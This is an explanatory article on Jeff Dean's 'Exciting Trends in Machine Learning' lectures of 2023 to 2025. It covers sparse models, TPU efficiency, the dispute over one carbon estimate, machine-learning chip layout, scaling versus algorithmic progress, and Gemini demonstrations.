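# Jeff Dean's "Exciting Trends in Machine Learning" lectures, 2023 to 2025

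## The lectures, the speaker and the ideas they assume

Between 2023 and 2025 Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, gave versions of one survey lecture on machine learning at universities and conferences in the United States, Ghana and Switzerland. In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples, whereas older programs follow rules written by a programmer. The lectures are worth studying because Dean was also one of the leaders of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, in those years. He covered fifteen years of research in an hour, so he had to leave most of it out. His choice of material, and how much time he gave to risk, are evidence of how Google's technical leadership presented AI to students and researchers. They are much weaker evidence of how well the technology works, since he was largely describing his own employer's research and products.

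Dean joined Google in mid-1999 and, with colleagues, built much of the software behind its search engine and advertising, as he recounts in *Jeffrey Dean*, his page at Google Research. In 2011 he co-founded Google Brain, a research team that trained neural networks on Google's many computers. He argued early on that Google would need its own chips for this work, which became the TPUs described below. He was head of Google AI from 2018 to 2023 and chief scientist from 2023 to 2026, according to Fore (2026), in *Ex-Google chief scientist tells Gen Z the trick is not to master*. He worked on much of what the lectures survey, and told his Stanford audience in 2025 that he was sometimes a collaborator and sometimes just the messenger.

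In August 2026 Dean left Google to co-found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific research. According to GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend*, its software is meant to propose experiments, run them, evaluate the results and repeat the cycle thousands of times. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, and that Google's parent, Alphabet, is a founding investor.

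### The vocabulary

Dean could assume that most of his listeners knew the terms. A general reader needs about eight of them.

A neural network is, in the words of Dean's slides for *Deep Learning to Solve Challenging Problems*, a "collection of simple trainable mathematical units, organized in layers". Each unit takes numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and puts the total through a simple function f:

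output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The weights and constants are the network's **parameters**. In a network that recognises animals in photographs, the first inputs are pixel values and the final outputs are scores for labels such as "leopard" and "cat".

**Training** is the search for parameter values that make the outputs right. A language model trains on ordinary text, which engineers split into **tokens**, which are whole words or pieces of words. In his Stanford talk, Dean gave the example of a text that opens with "Stanford" and has the next word hidden (transcript *Stanford AI Club*, 2025). The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gives the true next word, "university", the probability p, the usual measure of its error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out whether a small increase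 in each parameter would raise or lower that error, and the training program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats these steps many times with more text. Nobody has to label the examples, because the text already contains the next word. Dean calls this self-supervised learning, and he described the supply of examples as almost infinite.

**Scale** covers the amount of computation used in training, the amount of data and the number of parameters. "Every time we scale things up, things get better," Dean said at Rice University in February 2024, according to the university's *Google's chief scientist discusses artificial intelligence history and future at Rice*. The research on "scaling laws", which he cites in his written work, supports a more careful claim. Error falls smoothly as the three quantities grow, but each further cut of the same proportion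 multiplies the resources needed by the same factor, so each improvement takes more resources than the last. As an undergraduate, Dean trained neural networks on a 32-processor machine, expecting that to be enough to make them really good. He told the Stanford audience that he was completely wrong and would have needed about a million times as much processing power.

A language model's parameter count alone can be a misleading guide to how much computation it needs or how capable it is. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and is dense, meaning that it uses all of them for every input. Google's GLaM has 1.2 trillion but is sparse, so it uses only a small part of them for each input. By Dean's figures, GLaM needs half as much computation to run as GPT-3. His page also lists language models from 2007 with 300 billion parameters, which Google used for translation. Those were N-gram models,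 essentially enormous tables of how often short runs of words occur, and they were less capable than GPT-3 despite having more parameters.

A **TPU**, or Tensor Processing Unit, is Google's own chip for running and training neural networks. Nearly all the arithmetic in a network consists of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, and low precision is good enough. A chip that does little besides this low-precision arithmetic can do far more of it than a general-purpose processor. Dean traced the idea to a rough calculation that Google would have had to double its number of computers if 100 million people talked to a new speech recogniser on their phones for three minutes a day.

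Researchers compare models with **benchmarks**, fixed sets of problems with known answers. At Stanford, Dean used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. Benchmarks become less useful once models can solve nearly every problem in them. They also become less useful if the questions leak onto the internet and then into the training data, because a high score may partly reflect memorization. Dean said that there were "way too many benchmarks in the world" and that the ones less exposed to leaks were more interesting.

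A **multimodal model** takes in, and sometimes produces, more than one kind of data, such as text, images, audio and video. Dean argued for building them because some things are easier to learn from several kinds of data, since reading about a task and also seeing someone do it teaches more than reading alone. Gemini, which Google first released in December 2023, is a family of multimodal models.

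### Five trends, and what became of the fifth

The outline of the early lectures comes from a blog post. On 11 January 2022 Dean published a review of the past year's research, *Themes from 2021 and Beyond*, on behalf of Google Research, and arranged it under five headings:

1. **More capable, general-purpose ML models.** Language models were growing fast, and Dean wanted to get to a single model that could handle thousands or millions of tasks.
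2. **Continued efficiency improvements for ML.** He credited better chips, better compilers and better model designs, whose gains multiply together.
3. **ML is becoming more personally and communally beneficial.** This meant mostly phone features: photography in low light, live translation, captions for calls.
4. **Growing benefits of ML in science, health and sustainability.** The examples run from maps of brain tissue to flood warnings and screening for eye disease.
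5. **Deeper and broader understanding of ML.**

Responsibility is the main subject of only the fifth trend in Dean's post, although that trend's heading sounds theoretical. He discusses recommendation systems that keep promoting whatever they once displayed prominently, and translation systems that reinforce gender stereotypes. He describes tools for finding skewed data and for checking whether a model's statements have a source. He also covers research on interpretability, the study of what a network has learned internally, and on privacy, including the finding that outsiders can sometimes extract training data from large models. These are mostly the problems of a company with products already in use. Dean touches on responsibility under the first trend too, where he writes that Google vets applications of powerful models against the AI Principles it published in 2018, and under the third,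 where he explains how phones can keep personal data private.

Two months later, the list had become a lecture, and Georgia Tech's *Google Research SVP Jeff Dean On-Campus Presentation* (2022) announced "Five Exciting Trends in Machine Learning" for 8 March. The following year, Dean spoke to engineering and computer science students at Ashesi University in Ghana. Ashesi's summary lists all five trends in the original order, from more capable models to a "deeper and broader understanding of how the technology works". The only change is that the fourth now also includes engineering, alongside science, health and sustainability.

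Dean again promised "five exciting trends" in the abstract of *Some Exciting Trends in Machine Learning*, his April 2024 lecture at Purdue University. The abstract names general-purpose models, efficiency, applications in science and health, and finally ways to better understand ML systems and how they behave in the real world. It omits the third trend, personal benefit, but the lecture covered it, as Purdue University's *Google's chief scientist visits Purdue, discusses trajectory and future promise of AI* describes a passage on photography, captions and translation.

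The abstract for the Rice lecture, two months earlier, survives in a copy on a personal blog, *Exciting Trends in Machine Learning*. Much of the wording matches the Purdue abstract, but it has "several" where the Purdue text has "five", and it lacks the sentence about understanding ML systems and the mention of sustainability. Dean instead offers an overview of Gemini and its capabilities.

The Rice abstract shows that by February 2024 Dean could advertise the lecture without its fifth trend, responsibility, and that Gemini was now the main attraction. The later abstract still includes the fifth trend, so Gemini does not seem to have pushed responsibility out of the talk. The abstracts also do not follow the lectures closely. Dean's Purdue abstract mentions neither Gemini nor the AI Principles, but Purdue University reports that he spent much of the hour on Gemini and finished with the principles.

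Google Research had already split its next written review, *2022 & beyond*, into a series of posts. Dean's opening post covered language, vision and generative models, and responsible AI became one of several topics for later posts.

### The deliveries and their records

Dean adapted the lecture to its audience. At Hot Chips, a conference for processor designers, he spoke with his Google colleague Amin Vahdat, and the proceedings list Dean and Vahdat (2023), *Exciting Directions for ML Models and the Implications for Computing Hardware*, at 87 pages. Two talks from 2024 are better described as related to the survey than as versions of it. He gave *Exciting Directions in Systems for Machine Learning* at MLSys, a conference on computer systems for machine learning. *Advances in Machine Learning for Systems*, given at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, covered the reverse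 topic of using machine learning to improve compilers, memory allocation and chip design.

Dean dropped the word "exciting" from the title in 2025. That spring he gave a seminar called "Modern Advances in Machine Learning and What Will They Enable?", according to the University of Minnesota's *CS&E Alumnus Jeff Dean Returns to Campus for Commencement* (2025), and by the end of the year he was speaking on "Important Trends in AI". He used that title again at Princeton in February 2026, adding the question of where the field was headed (Princeton University, *CS Distinguished Colloquium Speaker Jeff Dean*).

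| Date | Place | Title | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2022 | Georgia Tech (forerunner) | Five Exciting Trends in Machine Learning | Event notice |
| 27–29 August 2023 (conference dates) | Hot Chips, Palo Alto | Exciting Directions for ML Models and the Implications for Computing Hardware | Slides |
| By 11 September 2023 | Ashesi University, Ghana | Not recorded | University summary |
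| 13 February 2024 | Rice University | Exciting Trends in Machine Learning | Abstract, university report, video |
| 10 April 2024 | Purdue University | Some Exciting Trends in Machine Learning | Abstract, university report |
| 2024 | MLSys (related talk) | Exciting Directions in Systems for Machine Learning | Listing, video |
| 15 December 2024 | NeurIPS workshop (related talk) | Advances in Machine Learning for Systems | Abstract |
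| 2025 | Zurich | Important Trends in AI | Slides |
| Spring 2025 | University of Minnesota | Modern Advances in Machine Learning and What Will They Enable? | University report |
| 20 November 2025 | Stanford AI Club | Important Trends in AI | Automatic transcript |
| 10 February 2026 | Princeton University (after the series) | Important Trends in AI (longer subtitle) | Abstract |

Ashesi University's report (2023) is dated 11 September but does not give the day of the lecture. The date of the Stanford lecture comes from Blockchain News' *Jeff Dean to Present Important Trends in AI at Stanford AI Club* (2025), a page of trading tips that relays Dean's own announcement. The page is a weak source on its own, but Dean's remarks in the transcript are consistent with that date. He said Google had released Gemini 3 that week and a new image generator that day.

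Dean warns on his page that talks with similar titles "sometimes end up having different mixes of content", so a slide from Hot Chips doesn't prove that he told students at Rice the same thing. Slides and abstracts are in his own words, but the slides leave out any qualifications he made aloud.

The Stanford transcript preserves asides and jokes, but speech-recognition software produced it and apparently nobody corrected it. MapReduce, Dean's system for processing data across many machines, appears as "not produce". DistBelief, Google Brain's first training software, appears as "disbelief", and the person introducing Dean seems to say he leads the "Gemma team", which must mean Gemini. Sentences break off in the middle. The time stamps end at 4:09, though the lecture had an hour-long slot. The transcript is good enough for following the general argument, but any number in it needs checking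 against a paper.

The machine-written summary above the transcript is worse, because its errors are harder to notice. It lists privacy among the risks of AI discussed in the talk, but in the transcript Dean, Google's chief scientist, tells the students that misinformation is a concern and doesn't mention privacy.

People wrote the university reports, which are more readable but also contain mistakes. Purdue University's report describes Dean covering 15 years of language models "starting with large-scale N-gram models in 2017". That date cannot be right, because he gave the talk in 2024, and his own page dates the work to 2007. The University of Minnesota's *Computer science alumnus and Chief Scientist at Google offers key lessons* (2024) is dated July 2024 but describes a visit 35 years after Dean's graduation. He graduated in 1990, so the visit was in 2025. The report also calls him "Jean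 Dean" in its first sentence.

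## Hot Chips, August 2023: efficiency, energy and chip design

Dean gave his Hot Chips keynote with Amin Vahdat, a Google vice-president responsible for machine-learning systems, four months before Google released Gemini. The products they showed were still separate systems. Bard, Google's chatbot, answered a question about TPUs. Med-PaLM 2 answered medical questions, PaLI interpreted images and text in more than 100 languages, and Imagen generated pictures from written descriptions, such as one of sprouts growing from a fairytale book and spelling out "Imagen".

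Under the heading "Where are we headed?", Dean and Vahdat predicted that one model that could handle millions of tasks would replace separate models, that sparse models would replace dense ones, and that multimodal models would replace those limited to one kind of data. Gemini was multimodal from its first release, and Dean told the Stanford audience in 2025 that Gemini models are sparse. The prediction was good, but Dean was helping to lead Gemini, so he was partly describing what his own company would build.

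### How sparse models save computation

Dean considers it wasteful to run the whole of a dense model for every token. The usual kind of sparse model, a mixture of experts, has several parallel sub-networks, called experts, at points where a dense model has only one. A small extra network, the router, chooses among them:

1. The router takes the numbers x that represent a token and gives every expert a score.
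2. It keeps the highest scores, often just one or two, turns them into weights g, and sets all the other weights to zero.
3. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs E, each multiplied by its weight.

output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₙEₙ(x)

An expert with a weight of zero contributes nothing, so the computer can skip it. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, and the experts come to specialise in different kinds of input.

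Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter it passes through. Dean and Vahdat wanted to use "just the right 1% or 10%" of a large model. GLaM uses at most 95 billion of its parameters, or 8%, for each token, according to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), which Dean co-wrote. A dense model of GLaM's full size would need about twelve times the computation.

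Sparsity doesn't save memory, because the chips must still hold all the experts. It also creates traffic between chips, since a token may need an expert on another chip. Engineers usually make all experts the same size and send each an equal share of the tokens, so that no chip delays the others. Dean and Vahdat wanted to allow experts of different sizes and structures, very uneven shares of tokens, and the addition of new experts to an existing model. The message for processor designers was that memory and the links between chips matter as well as the speed of arithmetic.

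In the *Stanford AI Club* transcript, Dean said a sparse model needs about one-eighth of the training computation to reach the same accuracy. A developer could instead keep the same computing budget and train a much better model. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, cite a similar published figure for Switch Transformer, a sparse Google model that trained up to seven times faster on the same resources. They also found that GShard, a sparse translation model, took 24 megawatt-hours to train, against 1,287 for GPT-3. That gap of more than fifty times is a poor measure of what sparsity saves, because the two models do different jobs and trained on different chips.

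### From the first TPU to Ironwood

The speech-recognition estimate behind the TPU comes to 5 million hours of speech a day, or about 208,000 people talking at any moment. Dean said at Stanford that he had guessed the number of users and how long they would speak. But the need was real, because Google had a much more accurate recogniser ready to deploy and only ordinary processors in its data centres to run it on.

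The first TPU, which entered Google's data centres in 2015, only ran models that had already been trained. Dean said it was 15 to 30 times faster than the general-purpose and graphics processors of its day, and 30 to 80 times more energy efficient. Training needs more computing power than one chip can provide, so Google then built "pods" of many TPUs joined by a fast network. Dean said a pod of Ironwood, the latest TPU in 2025, has about 3,600 times the peak performance of a TPU v2 pod. The Ironwood pod has 36 times as many chips (9,216, up from 256), so each chip has about 100 times the peak performance of a TPU v2 chip.

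Energy efficiency has grown more slowly. Dean put Ironwood at about 30 times the efficiency of TPU v2, and credited part of the gain to general progress in chip manufacturing. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a Google study that Dean and Vahdat co-wrote, gives the same figure. If both ratios hold at peak speed, an Ironwood pod draws about 120 times as much power as a TPU v2 pod. Real jobs can run well below peak speed. Patterson and colleagues measured TPU v2 at about 25 trillion operations a second on one job, against a peak of 46 trillion.

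Dean and Vahdat told the chip designers in 2023 that "we cannot assume power capacity is infinite". The industry mostly judged new designs by performance per dollar of total cost. Dean and Vahdat wanted it to also measure performance per watt and performance per tonne of CO2e, including emissions from building the data centre and manufacturing the machines. In their example, a server that draws an average of 500 watts for six years uses about 26,000 kilowatt-hours. Generating that electricity emits 12.5 tonnes of CO2e at the world's average mix, and building the server adds one to four tonnes.

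They also showed how software can limit the slowdown when power is short. In a model data centre of 20 racks on four power lines, one line loses 40% of its supply. Slowing the machines on that line by 40% would hold back an entire training job spread over 16 racks, because its machines have to keep in step. By moving work between lines and stopping small jobs, the control software reduces the slowdown to 3%. Another problem at this scale is that some faulty chips occasionally produce wrong results without warning, and in a large training job the error can spread to thousands of other components. Google repeated some calculations, looked for differences and replaced the suspect machine with a spare.

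### The dispute over one carbon estimate

In this keynote, Dean and Vahdat treated responsibility as accurate measurement of energy and emissions. They devoted several slides to a single estimate, which they called "misinformation". The slides contain nothing on bias, misuse or the AI Principles.

The estimate comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), which put the emissions of one neural architecture search at 626,155 pounds of CO2e, or 284 tonnes. Software for such a search tests thousands of neural network designs and keeps the best. This search took place at Google and produced the Evolved Transformer, a more efficient version of the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models. Patterson and colleagues, who include everyone who ran the search, calculated 3.2 tonnes, about 88 times less, and traced the gap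 to two errors.

The bigger error was overestimating how much computation the search needed. The search covered 15,000 candidate designs and 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues assumed that every step used a full-size Transformer on eight graphics chips. Google had searched with a smaller model, which cut the computation per step by a factor of 2.3, and had given it an eighth as much data per step. Correcting for both differences reduces the estimate by a factor of 18.7, to 15.2 tonnes.

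The other error concerned the equipment. Strubell and colleagues modelled Nvidia's P100 chips in an average data centre, which used 58% extra energy for cooling and other overheads. Google used TPU v2 chips, which did 3.3 times as much of this work for the same energy, in a Georgia data centre with an overhead of 10%. Together, these differences reduce the estimate by a further factor of about 4.7, to 3.2 tonnes. The Georgia electricity supply was about as carbon-intensive as the US average, so cleaner electricity did not contribute to the reduction. Google's correction holds up for the search itself. Multiplying 18.7 by 4.7 gives 88, close to the 95 given by the rounded factors on the slides, 19 and 5.

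The slides also contain a much larger number, "~118,000X less", which is misleading because it compares a search through thousands of designs with a single training run. It is 284 tonnes, the figure for the search, divided by 2.4 kilograms, the emissions from training the finished Evolved Transformer once.

| Job | Hardware and place | CO2e |
|---|---|---|
| Search, assuming full-size models | P100 chips, average US data centre | 284 tonnes |
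| Search, with the small models actually used | P100 chips, average US data centre | 15.2 tonnes |
| Search, as it took place | TPU v2 chips, Google data centre in Georgia | 3.2 tonnes |
| One training run, original Transformer | P100 chips, average US data centre | 87 kg |
| One training run, Evolved Transformer | TPU v2 chips, Google data centre in Iowa | 14.3 kg |
| The same run, after credit for clean-energy purchases | TPU v2 chips, Google data centre in Iowa | 2.4 kg |

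Strubell and colleagues listed the emissions from a single training run separately, at 192 pounds (87 kilograms). Google's run emitted 36 times less than that, or six times less without the credit for clean energy. Patterson and colleagues put the original Transformer run on P100 chips at 136 kilograms, more than the supposedly inflated estimate of 87.

Dean and Vahdat's third charge was that Strubell and colleagues had mistaken a one-time search for one that must be repeated for every problem. The separate rows in the 2019 table are evidence against this, although the heading above them, "Training one model", makes the confusion easy. Dean's own 2021 paper attributes the mistake to the popular press, and his 2022 paper attributes it to later research papers, rather than to Strubell and colleagues. Both papers are also much kinder in tone. The 2021 paper acknowledges that the details needed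 for a correct estimate were scattered across several parts of Google's original publication, and both thank Emma Strubell for suggestions.

### Did the footprint of training shrink?

Training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes, according to the 2021 paper, nearly twice the disputed figure. Correcting the estimate for an old search therefore gave little indication of how emissions would change. In 2022, Patterson and colleagues predicted that the total carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink within the decade if everyone in machine learning adopted four practices: using efficient models, specialised chips, efficient cloud data centres, and places with clean electricity. In their example, training GLaM emitted about 14 times less than training GPT-3, because it used 2.8 times less energy and the electricity in Oklahoma was about 5 times cleaner.

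Their main evidence was that machine learning used a steady 10% to 15% of Google's energy in a sample week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021. But Google's total energy use was growing, so machine learning's was too. Google used 15.4 terawatt-hours in 2020, and its parent Alphabet used 44.0 in 2025, according to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*. Even if machine learning had kept the same share, its energy use would have nearly tripled. Given how much AI hardware Google has installed since, the share has probably risen.

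Google's electricity demand rose 37% in 2025 and its suppliers' emissions rose 25%, while emissions from its own operations fell 2%, according to Brandt (2026) in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*. That fall depends on credit for clean-energy purchases. Ernst & Young's figures put emissions from Alphabet's purchased energy at 15.1 million tonnes of CO2e using the average intensity of the local grids, and 2.8 million after the credit. Total emissions rose 18% according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), which attributes the increase largely to the manufacture of AI hardware. Holmberg (2026), in *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom*, reports a 16% rise. Google calculates its footprint in more than one way, which may explain the difference.

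These figures don't separate training from everything else Google does, so they can't show whether the forecast was right. They do support a less famous remark in the 2022 paper, that making computing equipment was probably a bigger climate problem than the electricity used for training.

The 2025 study by Elsworth and colleagues also leaves out training. They measured that answering the median text prompt in the Gemini app in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours and emitted 0.03 grams of CO2e. Energy per prompt had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year and emissions by a factor of 44, mostly because of better models. The median describes a typical request well, but it doesn't show the disproportionate energy used by long and difficult prompts, which counts towards Google's total.

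Electricity demand can rise even as each prompt uses less energy, if people use AI much more. In a 2021 footnote, Patterson and colleagues accepted that cheaper training might similarly raise energy use by leading more people to train models, but they judged this a better risk than continuing with inefficient models.

Outside researchers have studied training directly. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia (2023), in *Counting Carbon*, examined 95 models from nine years and found no consistent rise in emissions within each task. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) reports that the impacts of training have grown and that efforts to reduce carbon emissions have failed to curb them. Frequent hardware replacement saves electricity but shifts part of the environmental impact to manufacturing. So far the evidence is against the forecast, though it has until 2030 to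 come true and was conditional on everyone adopting the four practices.

### Machine learning for chip layout

A new chip takes about three years to go from idea to production, while the models it has to run change much faster. Dean and Vahdat asked what would happen if a few people could design a chip in a few weeks, and proposed using machine learning to explore designs, test them and lay them out.

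Layout means deciding where memory blocks and clusters of logic go on the chip, ideally with short wires between them. Google used reinforcement learning, in which a program makes a series of choices, receives a score for the result and gradually learns to make higher-scoring choices. The slides compare the task to a board game, with about 10^9000 possible states, compared with 10^360 for Go. On one section of a TPU, human experts needed six to eight person-weeks and used 57.07 metres of wire. The program took 24 hours and used 55.42 metres, or 2.9% less. Across 37 blocks of a recent TPU, its layouts were better than the experts' on 26, equal on 7 and worse on 4.

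That is a strong result if the scoring was fair, but the slides don't define "better quality of result". They also compare the program only with people, not with the other layout software available to chip designers.

Other researchers had already challenged the work. In 2023, a paper at ISPD, a conference on physical chip design, questioned the method's performance, and Igor Markov later published a critical "meta-analysis". Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the ISPD team had not run the method as Google described it in *Nature*. By their account, the team skipped the pre-training on earlier chips, used a twentieth as many experience-gathering processes and half as many GPUs, stopped training too early, and tested on unrepresentative designs. They also objected that Markov did not disclose that he had co-written one of the three papers he analyzed,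 which was unpublished.

The missing pre-training is the most serious of these objections, because the method is supposed to improve with experience, and a test without pre-training measures a weaker version of it. The objection about computing power could count against Google, since needing far more machines than rival methods would be a real drawback. Goldie and colleagues also point out that Alphabet has used the layouts in its chips and that outside chipmakers have extended the method. This is good evidence that the layouts work, but not that other software would have done worse. Showing that would take a comparison on the same modern chip blocks, with pre-training included and the computing power reported.

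## Rice and Purdue, early 2024: Gemini, science, health and the AI Principles

By early 2024, Dean could point to Gemini as a working example of the multimodal model he had predicted at Hot Chips. He lectured to packed halls at Rice University in Houston on 13 February and at Purdue University in Indiana on 10 April. Between the talks, Google announced Gemini 1.5, which could take in far more material at once than the earlier version. Google also had to stop Gemini from generating pictures of people.

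### What more scale buys

At Rice, Dean attributed the success of machine learning to scale. He said things get better "every time we scale things up" and, according to Rice University, added that new capabilities then emerge "all of a sudden", or that accuracy on some problem becomes high enough for people to use the result.

Both can be true at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and chose the values that best fitted the actual scores:

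score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, roughly in a straight line. On a benchmark with a slope of 5, chosen only for illustration, they would score 6% a year before reaching 50% and 94% a year after. Progress on that benchmark alone would look like a sudden leap, although the models had improved at a constant rate.

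Long tasks have the same effect. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes without a mistake about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 82%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring and disappear under measures that give partial credit.

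Dean's threshold claim holds despite this objection, because users mostly care whether the whole task succeeds. He recalled that speech recognition 10 or 15 years earlier "kind of worked" but made lots of errors. But a developer can't tell from a smooth error curve when people will start to rely on a product, so the second claim is much less useful for prediction than the first.

### How much comes from algorithms

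Dean and Vahdat opened their 2023 keynote with three observations, including that increasing scale delivers better results. None of the three mentioned algorithms, but Dean had added them by 2025. In the *Stanford AI Club* transcript, he says that new algorithms and model architectures have also brought "massive improvements", and that bigger models with better algorithms tend to work better still. AI Frontier Lectures' *How Jeff Dean's Vision Shaped Modern AI*, a second-hand summary of the Zurich lecture, also lists algorithmic gains as a separate observation.

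This probably wasn't a change of mind. The abstracts for the Rice talk (*Exciting Trends in Machine Learning*) and the Purdue talk (Purdue University, *PEDLS Jeff Dean*, 2024) already credit "improved algorithms" alongside better hardware, and Dean had included model design among the sources of efficiency in January 2022.

How big is the contribution of algorithms? Ho and colleagues estimated it with a second equation:

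C = k log F + b

F is the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training, k is how much capability rises with extra computation, and b covers everything else that improves a model at the same F. The estimate of k comes from three families of Llama, Meta's language models, because models within each family share the same algorithms and data. The average was 0.168, so ten times the computation adds about 0.39 units of capability. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Better methods therefore cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. They also account for about 0.3 of the 0.55 units that the best models gain annually, slightly more than half.

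| Llama family behind the estimate | k | Yearly cut in computation for the same capability | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

The results for the three families differ widely. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure, but found no strong reason to exclude it. Across the whole range, better methods add between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year, or a fifth to nine-tenths of the total, which is too wide a range to establish which cause is bigger. The term b also includes better training data, which doesn't fit neatly under either "scale" or "algorithms".

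Other estimates are higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates progress at 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, against about 3 times in an earlier standard estimate for 2012 to 2023. The higher figure comes from the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation so far. It therefore measures how little computation later developers need to catch up, which may be easier than reaching a level first.

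The two causes also interact. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithms help more as training runs grow. In his made-up example, a mixture of experts improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and 4 in one 100,000 times larger. If that is typical, there is no single correct way to divide the credit, and Dean's later wording about bigger models with better algorithms is more accurate than his opening slide from 2023.

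Ho and colleagues give GPT-4.5, which OpenAI introduced in February 2025 as its largest model, a capability score of 2.09. The small o1-mini, released five months earlier, scores slightly higher, at 2.16 on its highest setting. OpenAI had trained o1-mini to reason at length before answering, so it uses more computation on each answer.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published newer evidence in December 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, was lead author of a 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress was the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to a forum post by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic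 co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that this count includes the training that follows text prediction.

Kaplan has access to the data, but outsiders can't check the split. Anthropic did not publish which algorithms it used or how much each contributed, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 points out in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). A run of 10²⁶ operations is still about 300 times the size of GPT-3's, and Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

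None of this contradicts Dean's sentence at Rice, which was about what happens when scale increases. But the university's report gives the impression that scale alone explains the field's success, and this does count against that view.

### Gemini on stage

Dean told the Purdue audience that Google wanted to train the world's best multimodal models and use them in all its products. Gemini came in three sizes. Ultra was for the most complex tasks, Pro was for a wide range of tasks, and Nano was small enough to run on a phone.

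According to Purdue University, Dean's first demonstration was an arithmetic or physics problem in which Gemini showed its intermediate steps and corrected a mistake in a student's handwritten work. *Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models* (2023), Google's first Gemini report, contains a similar example. A student calculating a skier's speed at the bottom of a slope uses the slope's length where the formula needs its height. Gemini reads the page, finds the error and works out the right answer. This requires combining handwriting, a diagram and physics, which is a good argument for multimodal training. But Google picked the example, so it doesn't show how often Gemini would miss such a mistake or "correct" a right answer.

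The second demonstration depended on the **context window**, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. A model can use only what is in this window and what it learned in training. The first Gemini models had a window of about 32,000 tokens. Dean gave Gemini 1.5 a 44-minute silent film by Buster Keaton, and it answered specific questions about it, such as when an event shown in a hand-drawn sketch took place.

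He also said that Gemini 1.5 could take in 10 million tokens. That figure comes mainly from a test in which Google's researchers hid one short sentence in a huge body of text and asked the model to retrieve it. Gemini 1.5 Pro found it more than 99% of the time, even at 10 million tokens. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 1.5* (2024), the film came to 2,674 frames, one for each second, and 684,000 tokens, about 7% of 10 million.

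The result was remarkable, but finding one odd sentence is much easier than understanding seven million words. When the researchers hid 100 items and asked for all of them, the model retrieved only a little over 60% at a million tokens.

Dean's figure of 10 million tokens for Gemini 1.5 was a laboratory result, and users did not get a context window that long at launch. In February 2024 the standard window was 128,000 tokens, and a limited group of testers could use up to a million. In May, a month after Dean's lecture, Google (2024) opened the million-token version to all developers and to Gemini Advanced subscribers. The largest window it offered then was 2 million tokens, in a private preview, which was a fifth of Dean's figure.

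Gemma, which Google released that February, is a separate family of much smaller models built with the same research as Gemini. Anyone can download them, but under Google's own terms of use. Purdue University's report also inaccurately calls Gemma the open source version of Gemini.

### From exam questions to clinics

Both abstracts mention applications in science and health, but the universities' reports describe no scientific discovery. The only medical application Purdue University names is screening for diabetic retinopathy, which Dean used to argue that a general-purpose model performs well in a specialised field once developers customise it. In the panel discussion afterwards, he put health care first among the uses of AI that excited him, because AI can draw on a wealth of past data when doctors make decisions (Purdue University, *Google's chief scientist, Purdue faculty discuss AI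 capabilities and responsibilities in panel*).

Med-PaLM 2, which he had shown at Hot Chips, tests that argument. It is a version of PaLM 2, Google's general language model before Gemini, with additional training on medical questions. In *AI and Science at Google*, slides from the same month as the Rice lecture, Dean (2024) credits "Med-PaLM" with an "expert level" 85% on US medical exam questions. That score is Med-PaLM 2's, since the first version got 67%.

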